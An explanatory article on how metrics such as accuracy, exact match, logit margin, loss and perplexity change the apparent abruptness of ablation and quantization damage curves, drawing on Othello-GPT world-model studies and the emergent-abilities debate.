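# How the choice of metric affects whether ablation damage looks abrupt

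## Ablation curves and what their shape is supposed to show

In ablation, researchers disable components of a trained neural network and measure what changes. A component can be a whole layer, a single neuron or one direction in the space of the network's internal activations. An ablation curve plots performance against the number of components disabled. Some curves stay flat over many removals and then drop sharply, while others slope down from the first removal. It is natural to read the sharp drop as a sign that everything depended on one shared part, and the slope as a sign that many parts worked more or less independently.

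The shape of an ablation curve depends partly on the metric. The same damaged network can seem to fail abruptly when researchers count fully correct answers, but gradually when they track the probability it assigns to those answers. Much the same argument comes up in the dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. It therefore helps to know what the vertical axis measures before treating a curve as evidence about a network's internals.

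### From layers to a chosen token

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words or, in some experiments, moves in a game. At each position it holds a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions:

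$$x_l^{mid} = x_l + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l^{mid})$$

The attention heads, $\mathrm{Att}$, bring in information from earlier positions, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$, a block of neurons, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the running total into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and a decoding rule picks a token. The simplest rule picks the token with the highest score.

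These stages respond differently to damage. A component that writes straight to the output adds some amount to a logit (leaving aside a normalisation step), and removing it takes that amount away. The effect on the probability depends on the logit's previous value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The chosen token may not change. Components also feed later components, so the effects of several removals rarely add up exactly, but they come closest in the logits.

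Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 23?" one digit at a time, so the correct answer, 391, takes three tokens. The table gives invented figures for the network when intact, after many removals, and after one more removal.

| | Probability of "3" | Probability of "9" | Probability of "1" | Strongest rival to "1" | Margin on "1" | Exact match | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
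| Intact | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Many removals | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| One more | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.58 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it depends on what counts as an answer. Scored token by token, the network in the last row still gets two of the three digits right. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only when every token is right, so the same network scores zero. The margin is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit among the other tokens, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The network gets the token right when the margin is positive. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability on each correct token. For the intact network that is $-(\ln 0.96 + \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.80)/3$,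 or 0.12 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among eight tokens.

Most of the increase in loss occurs between the first and second rows of the table, where the loss more than triples but exact match does not change. The last removal adds 0.04 nats to the loss and reduces exact match from 1 to 0.

### Removing one component or many

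Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because it has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. For example, a researcher might store the activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in".

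Resampling tends to keep activations closer to ones that occur naturally, but it tests only what differs between the two prompts. A component that marks the sentence as English has about the same value on both, so resampling leaves that signal intact, while zeroing removes it. The same component can therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under resampling, even when the metric stays the same.

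Researchers often ablate components one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, which lets them rank the components by individual effect. To produce a curve, they have to remove components cumulatively and choose an order. They can start with the largest or smallest individual effects, follow depth in the network, or remove components at random, often averaging over many random orders.

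The effects of removing components individually can be a poor guide to the effect of removing them cumulatively. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an answer needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it and removing the other does no further harm. If A or B alone is enough, removing either one does nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Transformers contain approximate versions of this redundancy in "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another head fails. They compensate only partly, making up about 70 percent of the lost effect in a measurement Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

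### A world model or a bag of heuristics

The shape of the curve might help settle what a network has learned. One hypothesis is that the network builds a unified world model, in which it computes a single internal state, such as the current position on a game board, and uses that state to make many different predictions. Damage to this bottleneck would harm all those predictions together. The rival hypothesis is that the network is a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that each cover a few situations and whose outputs add up to an answer. There would be no bottleneck, so losing one rule would harm predictions only in the situations that rule covered.

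Some of the disagreement comes from the loose use of the term "world model". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, an observer can decode the state of the world from the network's activations. In the strong sense, the network has one consistent model, instead of many local fragments, and uses it. Being able to decode the state is not enough reason on its own to expect a bottleneck.

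The standard test case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built in *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether a network trained only on sequences forms a representation of the process that produces them. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares from a vocabulary of 60. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when they left out of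 the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Since the games are random, the best a network can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained their own network on the same task and put the lowest achievable loss at 2.01 nats per move, a perplexity of about 7.5. Their network reached 2.03, while a predictor that ignores the game so far had a loss of 4.09. A loss curve for Othello therefore starts near 2, and a reader who assumes that a good model starts near zero will misjudge the damage.

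The evidence for an internal board comes from probes and edits. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations, here the content of each square. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes erred on as few as 1.7 percent of squares. Nanda and colleagues then got 99.6 percent accuracy from a linear probe by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Some of that accuracy is possible without working out which discs have been flipped. In Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, a baseline that uses only who placed each disc gets about 80 percent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this, at 74 percent. Nanda and colleagues' probe scores well above the baseline, so the activations do seem to reflect the flips.

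A network may encode the board without using it, so both teams also edited the activations to change one disc on the encoded board, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. Li and colleagues cut the average number of wrong moves per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues cut it from 2.72 to 0.10 by adding a single vector at each layer.

Brodjian and colleagues come closest to locating a bottleneck. They overwrote their network's activations with ones computed from a chosen board, and the predictions followed the new board only when the overwriting happened after the fourth or fifth of the eight blocks. They also stopped the network from attending to earlier moves from a given block onward. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats when it started at block 7, by 0.076 at block 6, and by more than 0.258 at block 5 or earlier. By about the fifth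 block, the network has gathered most of what it needs from the history and works from the information stored at the current position.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that their internal representations line up closely. They take this as considerably stronger support for the world-model view. It seems like weaker evidence than the edits on whether there is a bottleneck, since seven networks could share a bag of rules as easily as a representation of the board.

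In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees to individual neurons and found that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 follow compact rules about particular board patterns. Ablating such neurons mostly hurt predictions of the moves those patterns make legal. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, which should not happen if it reads the moves off a finished board. Editing the network's internal board still controlled its predictions in endgames, so they suspect that several circuits are involved. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello networks to output the board and found that the boards with errors frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.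 They conclude that such networks often recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

The training data may partly determine this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether Othello-GPT treats different openings alike when they lead to the same position, and distinguishes openings that lead to different positions. The version trained on random games did well, while a version trained on human championship games did badly.

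The two readings are also less opposed than they sound. Hundreds of local rules might compute the board, and hundreds more might turn the board into moves, with the board as a bottleneck between them. Even an ordinary program that checks every square for legality would look like many unrelated local tests if it ran all the checks in parallel. Counting rule-like neurons therefore cannot rule out a bottleneck, which is one reason to test what happens when parts are removed.

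### From a sudden fall to a bottleneck

A sudden fall in an ablation curve is supposed to show a bottleneck, meaning one shared state that many behaviours depend on. If there is a bottleneck, removals that spare it do little damage, and the removal that breaks it ruins all of those behaviours at once. If the behaviours rest on separate rules (a "bag of heuristics"), each removal ruins a few of them and performance declines gradually. The inference works only if a sudden fall is likely with a bottleneck and unlikely with a bag of heuristics. The metric, the order of removal and averaging can each undermine one or both of these conditions.

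A discrete metric such as accuracy can make gradual damage look abrupt. Suppose twenty independent rules each add 0.25 to the logit of the correct token, and a rival token would lead by 2.1 without them. The correct token starts with a margin of 2.9, which shrinks by 0.25 with every rule removed. The answer stays right through eleven removals and turns wrong at the twelfth, although the twelfth rule mattered no more than the first. The accuracy curve therefore drops suddenly even though the mechanism is a bag of heuristics. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete metric can make real contributors look irrelevant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, and can make one contributor look solely responsible because it happened to be the one that crossed.

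The measured damage also depends on which behavior is scored. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Ablating an internal signal for the direction of the destination did not make the network's turns less legal, but it badly damaged the network's ability to reach distant destinations.

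The order in which components are removed can create an abrupt drop in the curve or change where it appears. If two components back each other up, performance stays flat until both are gone and then collapses, even if the network has no shared state. If a single component is indispensable, performance collapses when that component is removed, whether it goes first or last. A bottleneck also doesn't have to sit in any one removable component. Othello-GPT's board representation, if it is a bottleneck, is a pattern across a 512-number vector that many heads and neurons help write, so removing them one by one may degrade the pattern long before erasing it.

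The Manhattan network shows that a shared state can fail only some of the time. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate internal map in the network, yet on unusually long trips it made an illegal turn in 8.5 percent of rides, mostly because the signal for the current intersection weakened and overlapping signals for other intersections interfered. Judged by behaviour alone, these errors had suggested an incoherent map. They argue that behaviour isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it, and that researchers should stop looking for one self-contained world model at one layer.

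Averaging can completely hide an abrupt drop. Suppose that one component out of $n$ is indispensable and that researchers remove components in random order. In each run, performance is perfect until that component is removed and zero afterwards. The chance that it survives $k$ removals is $1 - k/n$, so the average over many runs declines in a straight line from perfect performance to zero, even though the model has a single bottleneck. Averaging over examples has a similar effect. In a bag of heuristics, each prompt has its own margin and fails at its own point, so a thousand abrupt failures at scattered points average out to a smooth decline. A bottleneck should make the prompts fail together, but the average alone does not show whether they did.

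## How a metric changes the shape of a damage curve

Every metric in common use is a formula applied to a model's logits, so we can calculate how it changes a damage curve before running any experiment. The calculations below assume steady damage, in which each removal causes the same drop on some underlying scale. Any sudden fall then comes from the metric or the mix of test questions, not from the network.

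### Exact match over several tokens

Take an answer of $L$ tokens, and suppose the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is

$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match | Logarithm of exact match |
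|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 | −2.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 | −6.93 |

Between the first two rows, loss rises by about 0.1 nats and exact match falls from 0.90 to 0.35. Between the last two, loss rises by almost 0.5 nats, but exact match is already down to 0.11, so it can't fall by more than that.

The two columns nevertheless describe the same damage. The logarithm of exact match is $L \ln p$, which is $-L$ times the loss per token, $-\ln p$. On a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve is therefore the loss curve turned upside down and stretched tenfold. In practice, the size of the test limits this conversion because a small test cannot distinguish a small accuracy from zero, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If exact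 match is 0.001, a test of 200 questions will most likely show zero, just as it would if exact match were 0.00001. The paper uses the same formula to explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

The link to loss holds only if the model samples its tokens, so that $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct token. In the 17 × 23 example, the probability of sampling 391 is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.69 for the intact network, 0.28 after many removals and 0.25 after one more, so the last removal causes no sudden drop. Exact match fell to 0 at that removal only because the model always output the top-scoring token. Under that decoding rule, the formula still works if $p$ is the share of tokens that are correct, but the loss no longer determines $p$.

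If each removal adds the same amount to the loss, exact match loses the same fraction of its remaining value each time. Its curve is then steepest at the start, so raising $p$ to a power is not enough to produce a flat stretch followed by a fall. A flat stretch appears when each removal instead lowers the margin by the same amount. With two options and a margin of $m$, the probability of the correct one is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which stays near 1 until the margin is small. Exact match for a one-token answer then drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as the margin goes from 2.2 to −2.2. For ten tokens the same drop happens between margins of 4.5 and 1.4, and for a hundred tokens between 6.9 and 3.8. Longer answers fail much sooner, but the fall is hardly any steeper for a hundred tokens than for ten.

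The formula assumes that errors are independent, which limits its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to tasks with many steps, where a 99 percent success rate per step leaves less than an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. The paper treats this as only a baseline, since dependence between errors can push the true figure well above or below it. For example, if token accuracy is fixed at 90 percent in ten-token answers, exact match is 0 when every answer contains exactly one error, about 0.35 when errors are independent, and 0.9 when all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers.

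If an ablation breaks a bottleneck, meaning a state that many tokens of an answer share, it should spoil those tokens together, which would keep exact match above $p^L$. Exact match well above $p^L$ is therefore evidence that errors cluster, but only weak evidence, because uneven difficulty across questions has the same effect. If per-token accuracy is 1 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half, the average is again 0.9, but exact match is 0.55, even with independent errors within each answer.

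Tests on working models do find dependence. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on tasks such as reversing lists and adding numbers, and found that the independent-error formula fitted poorly. They propose that small errors in attention accumulate into an error vector, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the length of that vector crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

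$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 0.98 at length 50, 0.63 at length 100 and 0.22 at length 200. An independent-error curve through the same middle point gives 0.80, 0.63 and 0.40. Correlated errors of this kind produce a flatter start and a steeper fall, with no component failing outright. The formula fitted most of their data well, though it failed completely in one case. They varied the length of the task in intact models, so it is a guess that ablation acts like a higher noise rate. If it does, accuracy at a fixed length should also hold up for a while and then drop.

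The right value of $L$ is uncertain too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens in a long output depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If a 200-token answer has ten such tokens, and the model gets each right 95 percent of the time and makes no errors on the rest, exact match is about 0.60. Applying the same error rate to all 200 tokens would give 0.00004. The error rate can also change within an answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models' accuracy per step varies over long tasks, and that they may correct their own mistakes.

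### Accuracy and the spread of margins

When a model answers with a single token and always picks the top-scoring one, accuracy is the share of examples with a positive margin. Suppose every removal takes the same amount $\delta$ off every margin. After $k$ removals, the examples still right are those whose starting margin was larger than $k\delta$:

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = 1 - F(k\delta)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of examples whose starting margin is at most $x$. The accuracy curve follows the distribution of starting margins, so it is steepest where the margins are most concentrated.

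The table compares two invented test sets for the same network. In both, the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in one set and 2 in the other. Each removal lowers the margins by 0.5.

| Removals | Average margin | Accuracy, similar margins | Accuracy, spread-out margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
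| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 16 | −3 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On the first test set, accuracy falls from 98 to 2 percent within four removals. The same fall takes sixteen on the second, although the network is the same in both columns. A thousand questions written from one template will probably have similar margins, so accuracy will fall suddenly, while on a mixed benchmark it will fall gradually. If a benchmark has an easy part and a hard part, accuracy can fall in two stages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a related case, in which combining easy and hard questions creates an apparent threshold in model growth.

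*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) shows the effect in a real network. It studies a 28-layer model that chooses from a fixed list of options, and defines the margin as the log-probability of the model's top choice minus that of the runner-up, whether or not the top choice is correct. Removing the top eight layers changed 2.5 percent of decisions on the kinds of questions the model was trained on, and 24.2 percent on questions from four public benchmarks. The median margin was 5.7 on the familiar questions and 0.7 on the benchmarks. The two sets also differ in other ways, including topic and style, but one would expect a gap in this direction from the margins alone.

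Real damage does not lower every margin equally. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) shows that two options change places exactly when the runner-up's score gains more on the top option's score than the original margin between them. If no score moves by more than $\eta$, the gap can close by at most $2\eta$, so only decisions with margins below $2\eta$ are at risk. The paper studies quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Quantization disturbs the whole network slightly instead of disabling parts of it, but it is a convenient source of graded damage, and researchers have studied its effect on margins closely.

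The simplest account treats this disturbance as random noise. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested it on reward models, which score candidate answers so that another system can choose between them. Their margin is the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one. If quantization adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a comparison flips is

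$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of $2\sigma$ then flips about 2 percent of the time and a margin of $\sigma$ about 16 percent. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89 and 100 percent of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula overestimated the total number of flips every time, usually by 20 to 45 percent. It also explains why small models were more fragile. In one family, 24.9 percent of the smallest model's comparisons had margins below $2\sigma$, against 7.0 percent for a model about thirteen times as large.

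The same reasoning applies to different behaviours of one network. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that as precision falls, models keep refusing overtly harmful requests while bias in their open-ended writing gets worse. It proposes that training gave refusals wide margins. If so, the same disturbance could produce both the flat curve for refusals and the rising curve for bias, even if the two behaviours depend on the same number of components.

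Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, try to connect the spread of margins to the network's structure. They quantized the vectors that a model stores for attention to earlier tokens, and counted how many refusals of harmful requests turned into compliance. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent of its refusals at three bits and 91.8 percent at two. They propose that a model whose refusals depend on one critical layer will have similar margins for all harmful prompts, and will therefore lose its refusals suddenly. If refusals depend on many layers, the margin is the sum of their contributions, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of layers.

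This argument would let us infer a bottleneck directly from a sudden fall, but Xu and Kumarappan's team call it a heuristic, and it leaves out the size of the margins. If each layer contributes a positive amount on average, the average margin grows in proportion to the number of layers, faster than the spread does. The margins in the distributed model would then be *more* alike relative to their size, and its collapse could be the more sudden of the two.

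Noise also cannot explain the collapse in Gemma-2. Noise that raises margins as often as it lowers them can overturn at most half of the refusals, and Gemma-2 lost more than nine in ten. Two-bit rounding steps are 7/3 times as large as three-bit ones. If all refusals had the same margin, the flip rate would rise from 0.8 percent at three bits to about 15 percent at two. Something must have pushed the margins down together or broken the model more generally.

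Other evidence also suggests that the margin account stops working once damage is severe. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that margins predicted which decisions would flip when a quantized model kept its accuracy. In one image classifier, 84 percent of the flips under one conversion method came from the tenth of images with the smallest margins. Methods that badly damaged a model also flipped confident decisions. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives accuracy under noise from the distribution of margins divided by the overall size of the logits, but finds that the measured point of collapse depends on margins much less than the derivation implies. The starting margins therefore predict the early part of a curve well but the collapse poorly.

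### Flat curves over growing damage

Accuracy can stay level for a long time while the network gets worse. When *Sirius-Tiamat* removed four layers, the best-fitting line showed margins falling by about 1.3 on average, a factor of 3.7 in the odds between the top two options, yet only 0.4 percent of decisions changed. *HiFA4* (2026) looked for the same effect in language models by comparing only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after four-bit quantization of its attention. Accuracy on these questions is perfect by construction, but the gap between the top two logits had clearly narrowed, leaving those answers closer to failing under further damage of the same size.

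Accuracy can also stay level because many changes cancel out. In one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, quantization changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, or 3.99 percent. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy moved by only 0.03 points. Similarly, when *Sirius-Tiamat* removed eight layers, 194 benchmark decisions changed. Of these, 53 became wrong, 57 became right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. The model had been right on only 37 percent of the benchmark questions, so many of the changes replaced one guess with another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that answers were already changing early in pruning (permanently removing parts of a network), before accuracy had moved.

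Probability also has flat regions, near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99 to 99.9999 percent. If the other logits stay the same, the token's logit has to rise by 9.22, yet the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the loss falls by only 0.01 nats. An ablation that started at 99.9999 percent could remove 9 units of margin with almost no visible effect on either metric, and removing 5 more would then take the probability from 99 percent to about 40. A reader who saw only the probability curve would attribute nearly all of the damage to the second stage.

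As probability nears zero, it flattens out again, while the loss keeps rising by nearly one nat for every unit of margin lost. A loss curve is therefore flat at first and then close to a straight line, even when each removal lowers the margin by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda show such distortions in GPT-2 medium by restoring activations at successive layers on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 became a jump in probability, and the log-probability barely changed after that. The rank of the correct answer had already jumped around layer 15, when its logit passed those of the last competing tokens.

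Continuous metrics can exaggerate damage as well. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, removing seven layers lowered the model's average confidence from 92 to 35 percent, but the model still ranked its decisions from safe to doubtful almost as well as before. Dividing all of its scores by one well-chosen number reversed most of the drop. Someone reading the probability curve would conclude that the network was nearly ruined, when the removal had mostly changed the scale of its scores.

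Averaging over many tokens can also hide severe damage to a few of them. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, and an ablation lowers the probability the model assigns to ten of them from 0.9 to 0.001. The loss on each of the ten rises by 6.8 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.068, which multiplies perplexity by 1.07. Slight damage to every token could produce the same figure. Zhao describes a similar effect in training, where a model learns many separate skills one at a time. The model can learn each skill suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, because a rare skill accounts for very little of the average.

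Averaging over ordinary text seems to have diluted the damage in Xu and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B. At four bits, the model lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.03 nats. Part of the gap may instead come from measuring different behaviours, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and a refusal is a choice between ways of responding. LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, losing only 1.7 percent of its refusals at three bits although its perplexity had climbed to 31.0. An average over ordinary text can therefore understate or overstate the damage to a particular behaviour.

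### Whether the effects of two removals add up

Suppose a model chooses between two options, and two components each add 2 to the margin of the correct one. The components do not interact. The full margin is 3, so removing both components would put the wrong option ahead by 1.

| | Both present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
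| Loss (nats) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the margin falls by the same amount with each removal. Probability falls by 0.22 after the first removal and by 0.46 after the second, while the loss rises by 0.26 nats and then by 1 nat. Accuracy doesn't fall until the second removal.

Judged by accuracy, the two components appear to back each other up. But if the margin starts at 1 instead of 3, perhaps because the question is harder, removing either component makes the answer wrong, so both appear necessary. A researcher could report redundancy on easy questions and strict dependence on hard ones, even though only the distance to the threshold differs.

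Probability misleads in the same way, but less severely. From a margin of 3, the second removal lowers probability about twice as much as the first, so the components appear to partly compensate for each other. From a margin of 1, the first removal lowers it by 0.46 and the second by 0.22, so they appear to partly depend on each other. With loss as the metric, the second removal always adds more than the first. It makes sense to check whether such a pattern also appears in the margin before treating it as an interaction inside the network.

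The case for measuring in logits rests on a theorem in *Forbidden Facts*. If a component adds $c$ to one token's logit without changing the others, that token's log-odds rise by exactly $c$, whatever they were before. The log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and with two options they equal the margin. With more options, the log-odds compare the correct token with all its rivals combined, while the margin compares it with only the strongest. The effects of removals on the margin therefore add up exactly only as long as the same rival stays strongest.

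Wang and colleagues also measured how far additivity holds. They told Llama-2 chat models to answer a factual question without using a certain word, which in some prompts was the correct answer. They split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components that write to the final position. They then replaced components' outputs with those from prompts that forbade the correct answer, while preventing each replacement from affecting other components. Replacing about 35 components was enough to reproduce the full suppression of the correct answer. The combined effect on the log-odds was close to the sum of the separate effects for the first few components, but larger than the sum once many had been replaced.

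The design prevents components from affecting one another, so the excess must arise in the network's last steps, where the running total is normalised and the correct token is compared with all the others. Departures from additivity should be larger in ordinary ablation, where removing one component can change what later ones do, but a curved margin plot alone is not proof that components interact.

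### What rescaling preserves, and a definition of abruptness

With two options, probability is a strictly increasing function of the margin, and loss is a strictly decreasing one. Such functions can bend a damage curve a great deal, but they cannot change which of two damaged networks does better on a single example. The network with the higher margin also has the higher probability and the lower loss. If the example's score jumps at some level of damage, these functions cannot remove the jump, because they always map different values to different values. If the function is also continuous, it cannot create a jump where there was none.

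However, it can make the jump very small, as when 9 units of margin become less than one percentage point of probability. These limits don't apply to accuracy, because it gives the same value to every positive margin. Accuracy can therefore hide a real jump between two positive margins, and create one where the margin passes smoothly through zero.

With more than two options, metrics can even disagree about which of two outputs is more damaged. A correct token with a probability of 0.40 is the top choice if no rival has more than 0.10. At 0.45 it is not the top choice if one rival has the remaining 0.55. The correct token's probability has risen, but its margin has gone from positive to negative. KL divergence and total variation both compare whole distributions but scale differently when damage is small, although *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026)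 finds that total variation and the square root of KL divergence track decision flips about equally well within one model and dataset.

Averaging over questions can also make metrics rank networks differently, even with two options. Suppose one damaged network has margins of 3 and 3 on two questions, and another has 10 and −2. The second has the higher average margin, 4 against 3, but its average probability is only 0.56, against 0.95 for the first, and its average loss is 1.06 nats, against 0.05. All three metrics rank the networks the same way on each question, but a very large margin on one question can offset a failure on the other in the average margin, while barely improving the other two averages. Most published curves show averages, so switching metrics can change which of two networks looks more damaged and where a network's curve drops.

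Talk of jumps needs some care in any case. A jump in the mathematical sense requires damage that can vary continuously, and researchers remove components in whole steps. Every ablation curve is a row of separate points, and every change between them is a step of some size. A more practical definition is that the abruptness of a curve is the share of its total change that falls in the largest single step:

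$$\text{abruptness} = \frac{\max_k |M_k - M_{k-1}|}{|M_n - M_0|}$$

where $M_k$ is the metric after $k$ of $n$ removals. For a curve that only falls or only rises, this is 1 if everything happens in one step and $1/n$ if all of the steps are equal.

Abruptness in this sense also depends on the metric. In an example with two options, the margin starts at 5.5 and each of ten removals subtracts 1, so it ends at −4.5. For the exact-match row, the answer is ten independently sampled tokens, each with this margin.

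| Metric | Abruptness | Removal with the largest step |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.10 | All equal |
| Loss | 0.22 | Tenth |
| Probability | 0.25 | Sixth |
| Exact match over ten tokens | 0.33 | Fourth |
| Perplexity | 0.63 | Tenth |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | Sixth |

Depending on the metric, the same steady damage gives values from the lowest possible to the highest. Which removal appears most harmful also depends on the metric, so an abrupt step does not reliably point to an important component. Even a continuous metric can make steady damage look abrupt. With perplexity, 63 percent of the change comes at the last removal, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss.

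Schaeffer and colleagues used a related measure from earlier work, called an "emergence score". It divides a metric's total range by its typical step size, which is the square root of the median squared change. A high score means that most steps are small compared with the range, but not necessarily that one step accounts for the rest. The score is also undefined for accuracy on a single example, because the typical step is zero. The share in the largest step avoids dividing by the typical step and is easier to interpret.

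Both measures also depend on choices in the experiment. Removing components in pairs doubles the abruptness of the margin curve in the table, from 0.10 to 0.20. For a metric with no upper limit, the stopping point matters too. Stopping after seven removals instead of ten raises the abruptness of the loss curve from 0.22 to 0.43, because the total change is smaller. Two curves are comparable on this measure only if they use the same metric, step size and end point.

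## The debate over emergent abilities in language models

The argument about metrics is best known from a dispute over how language models improve as they grow. On some tests, scores stay flat across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Some researchers concluded that large models gain abilities suddenly, while others attributed the jumps to the scoring. Both sides have checked their claims by scoring the same models with different metrics, and ablation curves need the same check.

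### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When plotted against model size, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical size and is well above it afterwards. Many of the paper's examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Size alone does not determine when an ability appears. On 14 BIG-Bench tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later model PaLM beat chance, while versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA more than twice as large did not.

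Wei and colleagues realised that the metric might explain the abrupt jumps, since exact match can miss small gains until the whole answer is correct, so they measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six of the BIG-Bench tests. On all six, the loss improved among the smaller models while the usual scores stayed near chance. On the three tests that ask for a written answer, however, the loss curve also bent at about the size where the scores rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tests, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together until around the size where accuracy rose, and then separated. The difference between those log-probabilities works like an average margin, which is also a continuous metric, yet it grew late while the loss improved from early on. One of these tests has only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

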